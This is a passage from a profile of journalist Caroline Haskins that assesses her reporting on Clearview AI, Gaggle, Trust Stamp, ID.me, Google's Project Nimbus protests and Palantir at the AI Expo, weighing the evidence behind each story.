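Some agencies found Clearview's app useful. The immigration agency ICE and police in two cities told BuzzFeed News they had used it in child exploitation cases. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police said it had used the app in 15 such cases and rescued two children. But an officer in Fort Wayne, Indiana, said pictures of a typical armed robbery were often too poor to search with, and couldn't recall a case that had depended on the software.

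### Federal agencies missing from an audit

In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of facial recognition at 42 federal agencies. Ten said they had used Clearview. In the BuzzFeed News article *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use*, Haskins and Mac compared the agencies' answers with the logs. They found that five agencies had told the GAO they had not used Clearview, although the logs recorded searches by their employees. The five were the Capitol Police, the US Probation Office, the Transportation Security Administration, the Pentagon's protection force and the tax service's criminal investigators.

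The evidence was strongest for the last two, which had told BuzzFeed News in April that some employees might have used or tested the software. For the other three, the reporters had only the logs. The GAO did not explain the discrepancy, but said agencies had reported their own use and had chances to correct their answers.

The GAO had found that 13 of the 14 agencies using outside facial recognition systems could not track which ones their employees used, so the agencies may have answered honestly and still been wrong. Techdirt's *GAO's Second Report On Facial Recognition Tech Provides More Details* (2021) described the same problem in the first audit, when officials told the GAO that nobody was using the technology, then changed their answer to more than 1,000 searches.

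### Bans, orders and fines

In November 2020, BuzzFeed News reporters told the Los Angeles police that more than 25 of the department's employees had run nearly 475 Clearview searches, and on 13 November the department banned commercial facial recognition. *Los Angeles Police Just Banned The Use Of Commercial Facial Recognition*, by Sacks, Mac and Haskins, quoted an assistant chief, Horace Frank, who credited the reporters and said that the notice went out "when you brought to our attention" the employees' use. Authorised officers could still search a county system with more than eight million booking photos.

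Five agencies said they would pause or ban Clearview because of the team's questions. The Washington National Guard removed the software from a police training course after an inquiry revealed that an instructor had added it without permission.

*Finnish SA*, a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, also confirms that Finland's police board learned from BuzzFeed News that a child protection unit had tried Clearview. The police board reported a data breach in April 2021, and the data protection ombudsman later reprimanded the police.

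The link to BuzzFeed News's reporting is less clear in Sweden. The country's privacy authority, IMY, opened a case against the police "upon news in the media", according to its *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*, but did not name an outlet. It fined the police about $290,000 in February 2021.

Elsewhere, the evidence linking BuzzFeed's reporting to regulators' actions comes mostly from BuzzFeed itself. It said that Britain and Australia opened a joint inquiry in July 2020 "following" its reporting, and that Canada's regulators acted after it worked with the Toronto Star. Canada found Clearview's practices illegal in February 2021. *Clearview Ai*, BuzzFeed News' page of stories on the company, lists later orders from Australia and France to delete data. The regulators were also responding to Clearview's copying of photos, which Hill had exposed, so BuzzFeed can't take sole credit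 for the orders. Clearview also promised to close private companies' accounts after the stories about its customers, but it was facing several lawsuits at the time.

The British fine remained unsettled in 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice, but the company won its first appeal on the ground that the regulator had no jurisdiction. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reversed that decision and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal. An update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reported that Clearview received permission on 19 December to go to the Court of Appeal. A March note from the law firm Ashfords, *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), gave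 that permission as the latest step.

### Gaggle and school accounts

Haskins had used records requests at BuzzFeed News before the Clearview stories. On 1 November 2019, less than two weeks after she started there, she published an investigation of Gaggle, a company that monitored the school accounts of 4.8 million American students. She had the sole byline and drew on documents from 17 school districts.

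Gaggle's software scanned emails, documents and chats for banned words, including "suicide", "drunk" and "gay". It passed flagged items to contract workers paid about $10 an hour, who sent the most worrying ones to a smaller group of trained staff. Profanity accounted for about 80 percent of the flagged posts in the 17 districts. Many of the items in one Illinois district's emails were poems and essays.

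Gaggle claimed to have saved 722 students from suicide in the 2018–19 school year. When BuzzFeed News asked how it knew, the company said it counted a life as saved if the district reported one or if a student had written down a clear plan. A written plan doesn't show that the student would have acted, or that nobody else would have stepped in. In several of the Illinois cases, school staff already knew the child was struggling. Samuel Fasulo, a psychologist at NYU Langone, told Haskins there was nothing inherently wrong with the tool if clinicians and counsellors used it well.

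That September, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2021) published a letter that cited the story. Gaggle kept making the claim, and the EFF later reported that the company's marketing put the number of lives saved between 2018 and 2023 at 5,790.

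## Business Insider, freelance work and Wired

At Insider, Haskins reported on companies that check people's identities for the government. *ICE spends $7.2 million to increase facial recognition and location tracking* (Haskins, 2022) covered Trust Stamp, whose apps use facial recognition and GPS to track migrants. ICE had renewed a six-month contract with the company. Federal contract spending is public, so readers can check the $7.2 million figure, but it doesn't show how well the apps work.

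### Trust Stamp's exposed profiles

Haskins also found that Trust Stamp had exposed personal data, and Techdirt's *ICE Facial Recognition Contractor Leaks A Whole Bunch Of Personal Data* credited her with the story. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, the exposed data included names, birth dates and driving licence information from dozens of would-be customers who had tried the company's services with their real details. Several hundred other people had entered made-up data. The company's biometric templates, the numerical descriptions that software uses to compare faces, apparently did not leak.

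In an emailed reply to Insider, Trust Stamp's chief executive, Gareth Genner, pointed to two test profiles, "Heidi Sample" and "Test Alaska", as evidence that most of the data was fictional, and said the company had since taken every step to protect the database. Haskins also found that most of the profiles were fictional, but that dozens were real.

Techdirt overstated the story when it said Trust Stamp was leaking data "on behalf of the government". The real profiles belonged to people trying out a product, and there is no evidence that the company exposed migrants' records.

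### Inside ID.me

In June 2022, Business Insider published Haskins's *Inside ID.me's torrid pandemic growth spurt*, in which she asked whether ID.me, an identity verification company, had grown too fast to do its government work safely. It is her longest investigation from this period for which the company's replies are also public.

For its first ten years, ID.me had fewer than 100 employees and mostly confirmed that people were veterans or nurses so they could get discounts. During the pandemic, state unemployment offices and the IRS hired it to stop fraud. Its users rose from 20 million in January 2020 to 65 million in December 2021, and it hired nearly 1,500 people. Users submitted identity documents and a selfie. If the software could not match the selfie to the documents, users had to wait for a video call with an employee.

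Haskins concentrated on the employees who handled the cases; other reporters had already covered the software's failures. Techdirt's *Former Employees Say ID.me Grew Too Fast* noted that the company's founder, Blake Hall, had blamed some of the failures on users, such as those whose selfies showed only half their face. The IRS had decided to stop relying solely on ID.me before Haskins's story came out.

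Haskins relied mainly on interviews with nine former employees. Most were anonymous because they feared for their careers, according to Biometric Update's *How far did ID.me stray in reacting to Covid identity verification contract?*. One customer service worker, Myriam Samake, let Haskins use her name. The article ended by inviting other current and former employees to contact Haskins by email or on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

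Unlike the Ring stories, which used records requests that police departments have to answer, this story depended on former employees who could choose whether to talk and what to say. The nine were less than 1% of the people ID.me had hired, and unhappy workers are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. But they could describe things that no police file would contain, such as what a manager said when a worker spotted a fake passport. Readers can't question them, so the company's answers are the best check on their accounts. Patrick Dorton, an outside spokesman for ID.me, answered most of the allegations one by one.

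The former employees said ID.me expected them to judge a document every 20 to 30 seconds, verify about 40 people a day by video, or send about 70 emails a day. Team leaders showed them rankings of who had done the most. Dorton replied that workers took 80 seconds on average to review a document, and that the company encouraged them to ask for help if they couldn't decide within 60. Both accounts could be true, because the employees were describing a target and Dorton an average. He also said the performance measures were standard for customer service.

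Three email representatives said their bosses had sometimes told them to resolve requests from accounts they believed were fake. One recalled telling managers that some documents were "extremely fake" and being told, "That's not our department, approve it anyway." Dorton said that email agents did not verify users, and that when ID.me was unsure about someone, it leaned towards letting them in to avoid blocking a legitimate user. That policy is reasonable for doubtful cases, but the representative thought these documents were obviously fake, and ID.me holds the files that could settle the dispute.

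The same workforce also dealt with people who could not get access. Former employees described emails from parents with no food for their children and from people about to lose their homes. Some users could not give the home address the sign-up form required because they were living in their cars. Others had no computer or camera. The company was accused both of approving too many people and of blocking too many, and workers who have very little time for each case are likely to make both mistakes. Samake told Haskins that she could not have helped everyone and still met her quota.

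The evidence for the privacy claims varies considerably. It is strongest for the claim about a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, where reviewers posted doubtful documents for colleagues to judge. Some were real passports and social security cards, and anyone at the company with access to the channel could see them. Dorton said ID.me had shut the channel down and reminded staff how to handle personal information. He didn't say when, but his answer confirms that the channel existed.

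Former employees also said that email and video staff could look up any user's documents and selfie, even if they had never dealt with that person. Dorton replied that the company logged and monitored all such activity. Logs can help catch employees who snoop but do not prevent them from looking.

One anonymous former employee told Haskins they had taken home a company laptop with access to users' information before ID.me finished their background check. "Nobody was watching me," this person said. Dorton said the company was unaware of the incident and that new hires had to pass their checks before training. Readers have no way to tell which account is right.

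ID.me ended remote work for customer service staff in November 2021. Three people told Haskins that the company's email cited "security reasons", while Dorton said it was because vaccines had become available. Publishing the email would have let readers check its wording, but not the company's real reason.

Three Democratic senators, Robert Menendez, Ed Markey and Ron Wyden, gave Insider a statement calling ID.me's handling of private information "reckless" and "irresponsible". Biometric Update noted that they were already critics of ID.me's work for the IRS and appeared to be using the company's problems to argue for a federal privacy law. The story had reached Congress, but the senators' statement doesn't add evidence that the former employees were right.

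### Google workers and Project Nimbus

Haskins's next confirmed story about workers, which Wired published on 17 April 2024 while she was freelancing, covered Google employees who wanted publicity for their protests against Project Nimbus. Under that contract, signed in 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Virtually Islamic, an academic's blog, quoted her explanation of the dispute in *Caroline Haskins, Wired, Google Workers Protest Cloud Contract With Israel’s Government*.

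An important question was whether Google was working for the Israeli military or only for civilian departments. Haskins cited a Time report, published the week before, that Google was providing services directly to the Israel Defense Forces.

She also reported that No Tech for Apartheid, the coalition behind the protests, was made up of tech workers and organisers from two activist groups, the Muslim-led MPower Change and the Jewish-led Jewish Voice for Peace. Its members were not all Google staff, so its statements could not represent the company's workforce as a whole.

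Much of the story happened in public, so other reporters could check it. Alba and Love (2024) reported that the protests took place at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California, with sit-ins of nearly ten hours in New York and California. They also reported that the contract was worth $1.2 billion and that Google had fired 28 employees over the protests.

Google said that videos and complaints supported its account of the firings and called claims to the contrary "just nonsense", according to Fortune (2024). The campaign called the firings illegal and said it had not heard from a single executive in three years of protest. Neither statement settles the legal question. The protesters had an interest in presenting the firings as retaliation, and Google in presenting them as ordinary discipline.

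### Palantir at the AI Expo

Three weeks later, on 7 and 8 May, the first AI Expo for National Competitiveness, a trade show, took place in Washington. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, organised it. SCSP (2024) named Palantir as lead sponsor. Haskins covered the expo for The Guardian, according to the journalist Jack Poulson.

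She went back to the expo for Wired in June 2025. Palantir was again a sponsor, as SCSP's *Palantir, Accenture Federal Services, American Security Fund, Windsurf, and Arm Partner* (2025) announced. This time she became part of the story, and Roush (2025), in *Palantir removes journalists watching demonstration*, quoted her report that a Palantir employee had threatened to call the police on a Wired journalist at the company's booth. The expo was free and open to the public, including reporters.

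Techdirt's *Palantir Continues To Burnish Its Evil Tech Overlord Reputation* quoted the passage in which Haskins disclosed that she was that journalist. She had been taking notes, photos and videos during software demonstrations by partners in Palantir FedStart, which lets companies use Palantir's cloud systems to get certified for government work. She stepped away briefly, and when she tried to return, Eliano Younes, Palantir's head of strategic engagement, told her that Wired was not allowed there. When she asked why, he repeated himself and said he would call the police if Wired came back.

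Haskins was both the reporter and a party to the dispute, so readers depend on her account of what Younes said. She disclosed this, and by naming Younes she gave him the chance to contradict her publicly. Another journalist, Poulson, lent her account some support in *Google-affiliated military AI expo cracks down on journalists amid Code Pink disruptions*. He wrote that Palantir staff had intimidated Haskins, but did not say whether he had seen it happen.

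Later that day, security removed Jessica Le Masurier, a reporter for France 24, from the hall after she had been questioning Palantir on camera about a $30 million change to its contract with ICE. Poulson and another journalist, Max Blumenthal, filmed this. Poulson wrote that three Palantir employees, including Younes, then had him and Blumenthal removed as well.

Haskins reported, citing Poulson, that the journalists were later able to return. Poulson also wrote that Blumenthal was out for good about an hour after he returned, after asking a former head of Israeli military intelligence about the killing of Palestinian civilians. Techdirt counted four ejections by Palantir, including Haskins's. But in the passage it quoted, she had already left the booth when Younes stopped her from going back in, which is different from having security remove her from the hall.

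Palantir's motive is less certain. Haskins pointed out that its spokespeople had just begun attacking a 30 May New York Times story, which reported that President Trump had chosen the company to compile data on Americans. She also cited Wired's earlier reports that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was building a database to track immigrants, and that Palantir was helping it with a project on tax data. The timing makes anger at the press a plausible motive, but there is no other evidence for it.

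Poulson reported another possible reason, SCSP's statement that nobody could film without permission. Haskins had also been filming, so the rule might have applied to her. But by her account, Younes objected to Wired and did not mention cameras.

At the expo, Haskins could see how Palantir and its partners presented their products to potential customers. But a demonstration has the same limits as the Gotham manual, and the seller also chooses the examples.

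### Her stated views

Haskins gave her clearest statement of her outlook in 2019, when she announced on joining BuzzFeed News that she would write about capitalism and power. The stories she has chosen since then are consistent with that statement, but covering a protest does not mean that she agrees with the protesters. The accusation that Google was "powering this genocide", for example, came from the campaign against Project Nimbus rather than from Haskins.

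She discussed Palantir in at least two interviews in 2025. The first, WNYC's *The Secretive Tech Company Working With the Trump Administration*, was three days after the confrontation at the expo. The station's description refers to Trump's "plan" to have Palantir compile data on Americans, but Haskins might not describe the company's work that way.

In September she discussed Palantir's work and its growing influence in the government and large corporations on Tech Won't Save Us, a podcast that promotes what it calls "critical tech perspectives". In the episode, *Palantir is Thriving Under Trump w/ Caroline Haskins* (2025), the host, Paris Marx, brought up the company's connection to PayPal. By one account, Palantir began with the idea of turning PayPal's fraud detection software into a tool for counterterrorism.

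Haskins has no known articles or interviews on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.
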